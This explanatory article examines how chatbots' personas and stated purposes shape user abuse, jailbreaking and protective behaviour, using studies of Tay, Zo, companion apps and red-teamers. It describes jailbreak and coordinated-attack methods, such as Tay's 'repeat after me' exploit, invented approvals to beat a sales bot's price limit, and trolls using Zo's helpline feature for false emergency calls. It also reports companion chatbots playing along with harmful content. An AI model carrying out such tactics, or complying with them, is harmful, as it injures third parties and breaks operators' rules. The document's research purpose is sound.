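# How an AI system's stated purpose and persona shape whether users attack or protect it

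## What it means to attack or protect an AI system

The public treats some chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and service robots much better than others. People insult some systems, trick them into breaking their rules, or organise in groups to make them misbehave. They are patient with other systems, thank them and stay loyal to them. The difference comes partly from what the systems do, and may also come from the job each maker says its system does and the character it gives the system.

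*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compares two Microsoft chatbots built on the same underlying technology. Xiaoice, which Microsoft presented in China as an "empathetic ear", gained millions of monthly users. Microsoft withdrew Tay, an AI with "no chill", after sixteen hours because of trolls. The two chatbots were released in different countries and languages, so this comparison proves little by itself. The paper also compares two chatbots within a single culture. Users were friendly to the companion app Replika but often degraded the chatbot Mitsuku.

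A rival explanation is that different products attract different users. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,000 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where people compare language models. The share of conversations in which users harassed the model ranged from 0.54% to 7.21%, depending on the model. These rates differed most in users' first messages, before the models had replied. Presentation could still matter, because a model's reputation may help attract hostile users. But a simple comparison of two products cannot show whether a description provokes hostility or the users were already hostile.

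### Purpose, persona and operator

An AI system's *stated purpose* is the job its maker publicly says it does, such as companion, shop assistant or tutor. Its *persona* is the character it presents through its name, manner, gender, age and backstory. Together, purpose and persona make up its *positioning*. For example, the stated purpose of Microsoft's Zo, which succeeded Tay in 2016, was conversation and entertainment. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes Zo's persona as a "quirky, hip 21-year-old woman".

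An AI system's purpose and persona can vary separately. A mathematics tutor can be stern or playful, and the same language model can run both a bank's help desk and a virtual girlfriend. *How should my chatbot interact?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2020), a survey of 56 studies, likewise lists making a chatbot's purpose clear and designing its persona as separate strategies.

Stated purpose also has some legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes what its provider says in "promotional or sales materials", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act calls uses outside that purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if a provider could expect them from ordinary human behaviour.

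The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and sets its rules. (The AI Act also uses the word for importers and distributors.) The maker and the operator are often the same company, but a shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website is an operator too.

### What an attack can harm

An attack on an AI system can target the named *character* the user addresses, the *operator's rules*, *third parties*, or, if the system has a body, the *physical machine*. Attacks on the rules can also cost the operator money and damage its reputation. Third parties include people whom the output insults or endangers, other users, and the operator's staff. Calling the character a target does not settle whether it can be hurt, since people can also hate a villain in a novel.

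| Act | What the user typically wants | What typically takes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse: insults, sexual harassment or violence directed at the system | To let off anger, to feel superior, sexual gratification | The character; with a robot, also the machine |
| Exploitation: taking advantage of the system's cooperation | Money, time or some other gain | The operator, or whoever loses what the user gains |
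| Boundary testing: probing what the system will say or do | To find out, or to have fun | Often nothing |
| Jailbreak: getting output that the rules are meant to prevent | The forbidden output | The operator's rules; third parties if the output is dangerous |
| Coordinated attack: a group effort to make the system misbehave | A public failure | The operator's reputation, and the people whom the output insults |

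These categories overlap. An attack is coordinated when the people behind it organise, whether their individual messages are jailbreaks, insults or idle probing. When users of the forums 4chan and 8chan attacked Zo for six days, over 900 people took part and shared the weaknesses they found with one another.

Users can do similar things to a chatbot for different reasons. Brinkman and Grudin's team sorted 2,000 Zo users by what they seemed to want. Testers wanted to learn what the bot could do, and some relished "defeating" it. Trolls wanted an offensive reply that they could post to embarrass Microsoft. Abusers wanted to release emotion or to feel superior to a machine. Judges who read the complete logs often could not tell these groups apart. The first three judges agreed about only 20% of users, and trolls in particular were mistaken for testers. It is therefore useful to record what an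 act harmed separately from the user's apparent motive.

Automatic detection has the same problem. Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over the same messages. One searched for phrases aimed at the assistant, such as insults, threats and orders to ignore its instructions. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags toxic content regardless of its target. The classifier flagged only about 10% of the phrase search's matches as harassment. In a sample of 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged for harassment, 8.1% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others asked it for toxic material, such as racist jokes, which puts third parties at risk. Jailbreaks clustered in the opening message, while insults and threats built up over a session, which suggests that people plan jailbreaks but not insults.

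In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of conversations with three chatbots, the system itself was the target of 92% of the abuse. This is compatible with the very different figure of 8.1%, because the *ConvAbuse* annotators labelled abuse of every kind, whereas the 8.1% describes only messages in which a search for directed hostility had found nothing. Anyone who quotes a rate of "abuse" therefore has to specify its target.

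### What protection can mean

Protection also takes several forms. *Restraint*, or holding back from harm, is probably the most common and certainly the hardest to observe, because it leaves no trace in a log. A user who never insults a chatbot may respect it or may not care about it, and researchers can tell which only by comparing how people treat a system that is presented differently.

*Intervention* means stopping someone else from attacking the system, as when a passer-by tells teenagers to leave a delivery robot alone. It is riskier than restraint because it can start a quarrel.

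*Reporting* means telling the operator about a fault or an attack. Brinkman and Grudin noticed that some people who formed a relationship with Zo volunteered to point out its mistakes. A report helps the operator and third parties, but it may not help the character, because the operator may respond by changing behaviour that other users like.

*Resistance* means opposing a system's removal or alteration. It usually sets users against the operator, so even users who are loyal to a product may oppose the company's decisions about it. When Replika blocked explicit conversations in 2023, users complained that the change had damaged their mental health. Users later campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o in service.

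### Hard cases

A user who insults an assistant without changing what it does is abusing only its character, which is not a security incident. The insult may not break any rule either. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", but the ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration and pushback, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). A company that counted every swear word as an attack would mostly be counting users' frustration.

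A tester who gets a model to produce forbidden output and then reports how has carried out both a jailbreak and an act of protection, whatever the model's character. The tester has broken the operator's rule but may have spared third parties from someone less scrupulous. Whether the operator sees the tester as an ally or an offender can depend on permission. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization" and, in the same policy, asks users to report harmful output, so a well-meaning tester who reports an unauthorised jailbreak violates the first provision while following the second.

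Suppose a shopper talks a sales bot into a large discount. The shopper may be charming throughout, so there is no abuse for a rude-language filter to catch, and the shop bears the loss. If the shop authorized the bot to bargain, this is haggling, and at most the shopper exploited a generous negotiator. If the shopper invents a manager's approval to get past a price limit, it is also a jailbreak.

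The most awkward case is a devoted fan who uses a prompt to restore a companion character's old warmth after the app's operator has made it cooler and less affectionate. The fan sees this as a rescue and the operator sees it as a jailbreak. Both are right, because the prompt protects the character and attacks the operator's rules. If the operator added the new limits to protect vulnerable users, the prompt may also remove a safeguard for the fan. How users see such limits depends largely on whether they consider them part of the character. Some users who wanted sexual conversation with Zo took its refusals as part of the role, that of a cold woman who would eventually warm to them, whereas the fan sees the same sort of refusal as something the company has done to the character.

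Finally, a crowd teaches a bot slurs. The crowd is using the character to spread them, and the character itself is hardly the target. This harms the people the slurs insult and the operator's reputation. Some participants will have joined out of malice and others to see whether it works. Their motives matter for deterring them, but hardly at all to the people insulted.

### Why presentation might matter

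In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) gave the best-known reason to expect an effect. They argued from thirty-five studies that people automatically apply everyday social rules to computers, even while believing that this makes no sense. Researchers call the idea "computers are social actors". In its standard demonstration, people worked with a computer tutor and then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, much as people are kinder about a colleague to the colleague's face.

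That result has not held up well on desktop computers, where it was first shown. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people. The original compared 20 people and found average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, but in the repeat both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may exist only for new technology, though participants used to networked computers may also have assumed that the second computer would pass their answers to the first. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the idea should still apply to chatbots, which are new and give far stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

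People who are social with machines may still be less so than with each other. Schechtman et al. found crucial differences between how people behaved towards a program and towards what they took to be a person. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) studied politeness in a controlled experiment with 1,684 participants. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), politeness towards AI declined during the interaction, and did so faster than between humans. People also bully, flirt with and cheat each other, so a more humanlike persona could invite any of these behaviours.

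*Mind perception* means seeing an entity as having a mind, which psychologists commonly divide into agency (the ability to think and act) and experience (the ability to feel). In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people in which short texts described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience raised moral consideration for AI more than autonomy did, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. If those reactions carry over into behavior, users are likely to show more restraint toward a companion that its maker presents as having feelings than toward an agent presented as acting by itself. Stated purpose may matter even without such claims. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier work in which people thought social robots had more capacity for emotion than economic robots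 did, but no more capacity for thought.

*Warmth*, or perceived good intentions, and *competence*, or perceived ability, are two main dimensions on which people judge one another. In the scheme Khadpe and colleagues used, a toddler is warm and not very competent, and a shrewd executive is the reverse. These judgments differ from mind perception, since people can doubt that the executive means well without doubting that he has a mind.

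### Testing it

In a *framing experiment*, researchers change how they describe a system but keep its behaviour the same. Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people each read one of several descriptions of an AI and then plan a trip with it. The "AI" was a hidden human who did not know which description the participant had read and so could not adjust to it. Because participants were assigned to descriptions at random, any systematic difference in their reactions must come from the description. Comparing real products doesn't allow this inference, because their audiences, abilities and rules also differ.

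Researchers often measure attitudes, which are weaker evidence about attacks than observed behaviour is. Khadpe and colleagues relied mainly on a survey, which included people's desire to cooperate with the agent, and Pauketat and colleagues also measured attitudes. Kind answers take little effort and people give them when calm, whereas they insult a system when frustrated and play pranks on it when they have an audience. People may also misjudge themselves. Reeves and Nass warned against relying on surveys because their participants were unaware of treating computers socially. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in users of companion chatbots, who formed deep attachments to the chatbots while denying them "real" human qualities.

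Questionnaires can still be useful. In the politeness experiment the ratings were the behaviour being studied, because the researchers wanted to know how the answers changed depending on which computer collected them, not whether they were sincere. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment with a more direct measure. Twenty-two people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam, and the researchers counted the words people disclosed to each. Comparable measures of attacks are the insults people type, the money they keep, the rules they break and the faults they report.

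Users' behaviour also needs interpreting. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to check a sample of messages flagged for profanity, and it classified only 11.5% as profanity that the user was directing at the assistant.

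## Who attacks chatbots and why

Microsoft's records of Zo show in unusual detail why people attack a chatbot, because Brinkman and Grudin's team could read everything a user had typed to it. About a million people chatted one-to-one with Zo between October 2016 and October 2017. The team sampled 2,000 of them, 500 from each of the four messaging services that carried Zo: Facebook Messenger, Kik, GroupMe and GroupMe Direct Messages. It also balanced the sample between light and heavy users, and between people who used Zo at different times that year.

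Seven data analysts and two programme managers read 100 complete logs and described each user's motive in a word or two. They grouped these descriptions into seven motives with 18 subtypes. Three judges then read each of the 2,000 logs and picked one of the seven motives. If they disagreed, more judges joined until three had picked the same motive or seven had voted. The judges never settled on a motive for 133 users. About 30% of users needed six or seven judges, which means at most half the judges agreed on their motive.

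The shares below exclude roughly a quarter of the users, who tried Zo too briefly to show any real interest. An exchange is one message from the user and Zo's reply.

| Motive | Share of interested users | Average exchanges per user | What the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 31.2% | 60 | To chat, argue or practise English |
| Testing | 16.7% | 60 | To find out what Zo could do |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 72 | An offensive reply to show others |
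| Skills | 11.9% | 40 | Games, jokes and other set features |
| Adult | 10.1% | 90 | Sexual or romantic role-play |
| Companionship | 9.2% | 127 | Friendship, comfort or advice |
| Abuse | 4–5% | 46 | To release anger or feel superior |

The figure for abuse corrects Brinkman and Grudin's table, which lists it at 10.1%, the same as adult conversation. Their text gives 4%, and the other six shares add up to 95.2%, leaving 4.8%, so the 10.1% is almost certainly a copying error. At 4% or 5%, the study's findings about abusers rest on several dozen people. The abuse category also covers only non-sexual abuse. The judges counted someone who demanded nude pictures from Zo as an adult user, although many people would call that sexual harassment.

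These shares can't be applied to all of Zo's users, because the team deliberately balanced the sample. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are heavy users, and 30% of those are trolls, compared with 10% of everyone else. Trolls then make up 11% of all users, but 20% of a sample with equal numbers of heavy and light users. Estimating the real rate would require knowing how large each group was among the million users. Zo also probably drew more trolls than an unknown company's chatbot would have, because it launched in the same year that trolls had forced Microsoft to withdraw Tay.

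### Trolls, angry users and manipulators

Trolls raised one sensitive subject after another, and when Zo engaged with one, they pushed for the worst reply they could get. Most of them saw Zo's character only as a way to get at Microsoft. Alt-right trolls, whom the team counted separately, cared more about the character. They reacted with disgust when Zo seemed liberal and with excitement when it seemed racist. They also threatened to publish the personal details of Microsoft employees.

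Trolls also used Zo to harm people who had nothing to do with it. They discovered that Zo offered a helpline link to anyone who mentioned suicide, and they feigned distress to send emergency services to other people on false calls. Microsoft had to discontinue the service, so users who really were suicidal lost it too.

Abusers directed their hostility at Zo itself. Those who were *venting* often began with harmless small talk, then turned on Zo at the slightest provocation. They complained that it was insensitive, ignored its apologies and eventually insulted it. Those who were *raging* often didn't converse with Zo and kept cursing even after it stopped replying.

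The *manipulators* were more patient. They started out like ordinary conversationalists or testers, then tried to break down Zo's character, for example by telling it to call them "master". They kept up this role-play whatever Zo replied. A few chatted with Zo almost daily, built elaborate stories around it and noticed subtle changes after engineers updated it. They were among the most engaged users in the study, so an operator that judged users by time spent would have rated them highly.

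Almost everyone began by testing Zo, with questions such as "What is 1+1?". Most people then found something they liked, or left. The 16.7% whom the judges labelled as testers are those who never moved on. Friendships also changed, and often became romantic or sexual. Each label therefore summarises a user's history, and the same user could look like a tester in the first session and a manipulator in the tenth. An operator that blocked everyone who probed Zo's limits on the first day would have lost many users who later befriended Zo.

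The judges inferred what these users wanted from what they typed, without asking them. This is hardest with insults, which can be playful. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* describes earlier research in which people playfully insulted and provoked AI agents. It also mentions the many free add-ons, often written by amateurs, that make Amazon's Alexa insult its users for fun.

### Anger at bad answers

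Some venting has little to do with a chatbot's character. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), software engineers named repeated wrong answers as one of the most common causes of frustration. They were most annoyed when the model repeated errors after they had corrected it, and they called it "stubborn".

Conversation logs fit this account. Zeng and colleagues' phrase search of the logs flagged hostility in 3.16% of messages that came right after an apology from the assistant, compared with 1.66% of messages after other replies. The link held when they used a separate classifier and when they excluded conversations that contained a jailbreak. A mistake can cause both the apology and the insult, so the link doesn't show that apologies annoy people. But more than half of the genuine apologies they checked deflected the complaint without fixing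 anything.

Hostility builds up over a session, and not merely because calmer people leave early. Zeng and colleagues followed a fixed set of conversations with at least twelve user messages, and the share of messages flagged for profanity, insults, threats or hate still rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Many individual flags were wrong, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

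Users' personal traits may also matter. In *Exploring the influence of user characteristics on verbal aggression towards social chatbots*, Chin and Yi (2025) had 33 people use a Telegram chatbot for ten days. Gender, a computing-related degree and a tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot all affected users' moral emotions and how capable they thought it was. Users who swore at the chatbot also came to see it as less capable, helpful and likeable. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether swearing lowered their opinion or a low opinion made them swear.

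### Ordinary users who push past a refusal

Far more people push against a chatbot's limits than set out to abuse one. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, selected to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They invited those who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week to take a longer survey and received 906 usable responses.

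Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, and 351 said yes. They then asked whether the person had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused at first. They didn't use the word "jailbreaking", because people may do it without knowing the word. In total, 231 people had tried, which is about a quarter of the whole sample and about two-thirds of those who had met a refusal. Grosse and Ebert also give the share of the sample as 27% and 28%, which fit a smaller base of 834 answers.

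Of them, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted the information. These groups overlap because 103 people gave more than one reason.

Grosse and Ebert define a jailbreak very broadly. Their definition covers both someone who wants instructions for a crime and someone who rewords an innocent question that the chatbot misunderstood. Even a single failed attempt counts. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misinterpreted the request and that there was nothing wrong with it. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking" does.

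The survey also can't show how many people act out of malice. Respondents could choose fun, information, exploration or "other", but not anger or a desire to embarrass the company. Even anonymous respondents might hesitate to write in such a motive.

Women made up 42% of Grosse and Ebert's sample but only 26% of those who had tried to get round a refusal. People who felt more confident with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But a statistical model that combined such traits could not predict who would try. An operator would therefore learn little about a user's intentions from a demographic profile.

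The people in this survey were fairly early users. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, 49% of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed its question wording in between. Later users may be less inclined to experiment, and newer chatbots may refuse different things, so the UK figure could have risen or fallen since.

The study by Zeng and colleagues is more recent, but its conversations are from 2023. After correcting for false matches, they estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages. This is compatible with a quarter of UK users having tried to get round a refusal, because that figure includes everyone who has tried at least once. Someone who tries once in 500 messages is part of the quarter, even though only 0.2% of their messages are attempts. The 0.90% may be too high for ordinary products,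 because people comparing models often probe them.

The phrase search flagged 6,403 messages in those logs as jailbreaks, but they contained only 2,199 different texts, so many senders had evidently pasted in a prompt that they or someone else had used before. The people who invent such prompts are a smaller group and may have different motives.

### Skilled testers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, an artist, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

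Most of the interviewees attacked chatbots in their own time because they enjoyed it. Some found it hard to stop being curious, and one would spend an hour or two on a question that had come up by chance. Another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about what the models might do. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Others hoped to find security holes or biases before companies built the models into products.

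Some interviewees also had outside rewards. A few attacked models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so. Many mentioned social credit, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a humorous ChatGPT experiment. Like Zo's trolls, these interviewees enjoyed an audience. But trolls post a chatbot's bad replies to embarrass the company, while the interviewees often posted them to warn others or show off a clever idea.

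All 28 interviewees said they meant no harm. This is weak evidence about attackers in general, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their methods openly, and someone who uses a jailbreak for fraud has reason to stay quiet. The researchers also defined the activity as non-malicious. The interviewees were mostly men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

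The interviewees most often talked about the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often as an object they could push around. Only a few talked as if it were a captive or a servant. One interviewee defined the activity as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. If that view is typical, skilled testers are competing against the company that set the limits, and a friendlier character would give them little reason to stop.

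### Harmful exchanges with companions

Companion apps are a useful comparison because many of their users feel affection for the character. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about companion chatbots. Using OpenAI's moderation classifier, they found strongly harmful content in about 27% of the conversations and concluded that users "overwhelmingly initiate" it.

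Their own counts support a weaker claim. They recorded when each side's messages first passed the classifier's threshold in four categories. At the first turn, users were ahead in all four:

| First turn | Users | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 827 | 679 |
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 |

From the second turn on, chatbots were flagged first more often than users for harassment, sexual content and violence. Over the four turns that Chu and colleagues list, chatbots received more of the first flags for harassment (2,339 compared with 1,947) and violence (1,909 compared with 1,476). The screenshots are short, typically five turns, and rarely show the start of a conversation, so a user who appears to begin a violent exchange may be replying to an earlier message that the screenshot leaves out.

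The classifier can't distinguish an attack from a story. Threatening the chatbot and narrating a murder in a shared adventure can both trigger the violence flag. Chu and colleagues estimate that the chatbots played along with 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. These estimates are rough because the language model that sorted the replies agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time.

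The 27% figure is weak evidence about private conversations, because people post the exchanges they find funny or shocking. Humour was the largest theme in the comments on posts with harmful replies, so users had an audience that rewarded them for extreme examples. Forum rules also affect what people post. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of what users discuss in such communities, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Some of those forums ban explicit material, and users may keep it to themselves even where it is allowed.

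### Which motives positioning could change

None of these studies varied how a maker presented its chatbot, so they can only suggest which motives depend on presentation. The most likely ones are those that need a particular kind of character. A manipulator wants someone to dominate, and Zo suited that well because Microsoft presented it as a young woman and it had to answer almost every message. Much of the sexual role-play also needs a particular kind of character. A chatbot that its maker presents as a plain tool offers these users less.

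They may go elsewhere, though. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user of the companion service Character.AI who found its filter frustrating and looked for chatbots without one. Others stay and still get the content they want. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), some Character.AI users described sexually explicit scenes that the service should presumably have filtered out. Changing a chatbot's character could therefore drive these users away from one product without reducing the total amount of abuse.

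A chatbot's persona and stated purpose only partly explain why users vent at it. Some of Zo's users lost their temper because they found it rude or insensitive, and people are less likely to expect tact from a search box. A modest description of the chatbot might also spare users some disappointment. But someone who has had the same wrong answer four times will probably be angry with any chatbot, however it is described.

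A chatbot's stated purpose and persona are unlikely to do much to deter trolls whose real target is the company. Zo had a new name and stronger defences than Tay, yet Microsoft's monitors first noticed the organised attack on it because the word "Tay" suddenly appeared in so many messages. The attackers evidently remembered that Zo came from the same company. Alt-right trolls are a partial exception because they responded to the views they thought Zo held, and a character without apparent politics would give them less to react to.

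Almost everyone tests a new chatbot out of curiosity, so that motive is hard to remove. The chatbot's stated purpose could still influence what they test, and a maker that boasts about its safeguards may attract people who want to prove it wrong. Professional testers will attack whatever system their employer assigns.

People who want a particular output from a chatbot care least about its persona. A novelist who wants a gory scene, for example, would ask any chatbot that could write it. The chatbot's presentation might send such a user to a different product, but the request would be the same. If the request is harmless, the operator can remove the reason for the jailbreak by letting the chatbot fulfill it.

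## Warm and competent product descriptions, and the case of Tay

Khadpe and colleagues varied how a chatbot was described in three experiments with American adults from the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 140 people planned a holiday from Montreal in a chat window, comparing New York, Berlin and Paris before choosing a hotel and two flights. Before the chat, most read that the bot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person, such as a toddler. A control group read no description.

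To choose the descriptions, the researchers collected 50 ratings of each candidate from separate participants, on scales from 1 to 5. They then picked four that covered every combination of high and low warmth and competence.

| Description | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 1.54 | 3.36 |
| Inexperienced teenager | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Shrewd travel executive | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| Trained professional travel assistant | 4.05 | 3.62 |

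Five customer-support workers took turns playing the bot, without knowing which description each participant had read. They answered in an emotionally neutral tone from a fixed list of hotels and flights. If a participant asked about anything else, the workers said they did not have the information. At the end, the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked, and excluded 13 who suspected that a human was answering.

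After the chat, participants rated how likely they would be to cooperate with the AI and to help it. The researchers averaged the two answers:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of the description | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Competence of the description | 3.69 | 4.39 |

Warm descriptions made people more willing to cooperate, and competent descriptions made them less willing. The gap for competence is almost twice as large, and the effect of warmth is less certain. Khadpe and colleagues report that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for warmth less than 1% of the time, but their test statistic gives a figure of about 1.6%.

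The second experiment used five fairly warm descriptions that ranged from low to high competence, with about 20 people for each. The toddler again scored highest for cooperation, at 4.50, but the middle schooler, the next least competent, scored lowest, at 3.52. The young student scored 3.82, the recent graduate 3.95 and the trained professional 3.87. The differences among the four descriptions other than the toddler were not statistically significant, so the results don't show that each step down in competence makes people more cooperative. The toddler may be a special case, because one of the two questions was about helping, and people expect to help a toddler more than to help a professional.

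### Why competence had the opposite effect before use

In the third experiment, 80 new participants each read one of the four original descriptions but never used the bot. This time, describing the bot as competent made people more willing to cooperate with it (an average of 2.80, compared with 1.58 for the other descriptions) and more interested in trying it (2.95 compared with 1.50). The "trained professional" description scored highest on both measures.

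The likeliest reason for the reversal is that these people had only the description to go on, and few travellers want a toddler to book their flights. Participants in the first experiment had already planned a holiday with a competent human by the time they gave their scores. The first experiment also recorded what people expected before the chat, which makes it possible to see how their opinions moved:

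| | Expected before use | Rated after use |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, low-competence description | 2.41 | 4.02 |
| Usability, high-competence description | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| Warmth, low-warmth description | 2.71 | 3.50 |
| Warmth, high-warmth description | 3.53 | 3.64 |

Psychologists have two theories about how expectations affect judgment. In *assimilation* theory, people adjust their judgment towards what they expected, so praise in advance makes the same experience seem better. In one study that Khadpe and colleagues cite, people rated an interactive system higher if they had first seen a positive review of it. In *contrast* theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Some users of Amazon's Alexa, for example, discovered its hidden jokes, came to expect more of it, and were then disappointed by its limits.

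The usability ratings fit contrast theory, since people who had expected little of the bot ended up rating it higher than people who had expected a lot. However, the competent descriptions did not lead to disappointment on average. Ratings rose in both groups, but people who had expected little were more pleasantly surprised. That surprise depended on the bot performing as well as a person. A chatbot that its maker compares to a toddler, and that also plans trips badly, would not produce it.

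The results for warmth only partly fit assimilation theory. The theory predicts that people who read a warm description of the bot will be more willing to cooperate afterwards and will also find the bot warmer. They were more willing to cooperate, but the difference in perceived warmth (3.64 versus 3.50) was not significant.

Some of the reversal could come from differences in the questions. Both groups said how likely they were to cooperate with the system, but people who had only read a description also said how likely they were to tolerate its errors, while people who had used it said how likely they were to help it. The first experiment also paid everyone to use the bot, whatever they thought of the description. On the open market, someone put off by a bot described as a toddler wouldn't try it, and so wouldn't find out that it was better than they expected.

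For this reason, Khadpe and colleagues don't recommend modest descriptions for every product. They suggest, among other things, advertising a competent assistant and lowering expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having it say it is still learning. Brinkman and Grudin warn that "I'm learning" could undermine trust in an assistant that claims expertise, because a human expert would seldom say it.

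### What people did in the chats

Khadpe and colleagues also compared the conversations themselves, using a program that counts words in categories such as positive and negative emotion. The counts did not differ significantly between descriptions. They provide no evidence that people were ruder to the AI when it was described as a shrewd executive than when it was described as a toddler, though the program could have missed subtler changes in tone.

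Conversations averaged 101 words after a warm description and 82 after a cold one, and people typically spent about four minutes longer with the bot described as warm. They also asked it more questions and explored what it could do. An operator worried about attacks can't be sure this effect is good, since boundary testing also begins with curiosity.

The experiment had little chance of finding abuse. Participants were paid to complete a structured task, worked with a competent bot, and had no audience. Abuse is also rare. Suppose each of the 112 people who read a description sent ten messages, and 0.90% of those messages were hostile, the rate of mistreatment Zeng and colleagues estimated for ordinary logs. That would give about ten hostile messages in the whole experiment, far too few to compare four descriptions. The results are therefore about willingness to cooperate. Someone less willing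 to help a bot may ignore it or close the window without insulting it.

Later research has also tried nonhuman descriptions. In *Great Chain of Agents*, Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022) had 341 crowdworkers do small tasks with a text chatbot, which was described using six metaphors from an old hierarchy that runs from God through humans, animals and plants down to objects. Presenting the chatbot as a book reduced the mental effort that workers reported, but also made them less motivated. This supports the idea that a label can change how people experience a task. But the study focused on engagement and trust, and its results don't show whether people would insult a chatbot presented as a book less than one presented as a person.

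### How trolls defeated Tay

Microsoft released Tay in the United States on 23 March 2016. Tay's Twitter profile described it as "Microsoft's A.I. fam from the Internet that's got zero chill", slang for a friend with no restraint. According to the Prindle Institute, the profile also read, "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

Tay's stated purpose was to entertain people while Microsoft studied "conversational understanding". In a radio interview carried by WCLK (2016), the reporter Alex Kantrowitz said Tay needed much more personality than Siri because it had to make people feel they were having a good time, whereas Siri is for getting things done or finding things out.

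Microsoft gave Tay the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes and offered "fun but honest comments" on people's selfies. Microsoft had trained it partly on material from improvisational comedians. Journalists who tried it in the first hours found it funny, sometimes rude, and willing to take sides.

The attack began a few hours after the release, when someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The most useful feature the attackers found was a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. Kantrowitz said that people used it after failing to get bigoted answers out of Tay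 with ordinary questions. Using it required no skill, and it put the attackers' words on an account that carried Microsoft's name.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets did not directly repeat a user's words. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this reply as evidence that Tay had absorbed language from the trolls. That may be true, but one reply is weak evidence, because Microsoft had also trained Tay on public data from the internet, and Tay could have produced the sentence without the trolls' influence.

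Tay had over 50,000 followers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of its launch, after Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets.

Two parts of Tay's presentation could have encouraged the attack. "Zero chill" suggested that Tay might say something outrageous, which is what a troll wants to post. The promise that Tay would learn, which it reinforced by tweeting "teach me?" at users, gave people a reason to think their efforts would have a lasting effect. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiments, people were especially willing to help a bot they thought of as a toddler. Tay's trolls also treated it as something to teach, but they taught it slurs, so the safety of inviting people to help a chatbot learn depends on who accepts.

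### Xiaoice, the sympathetic listener

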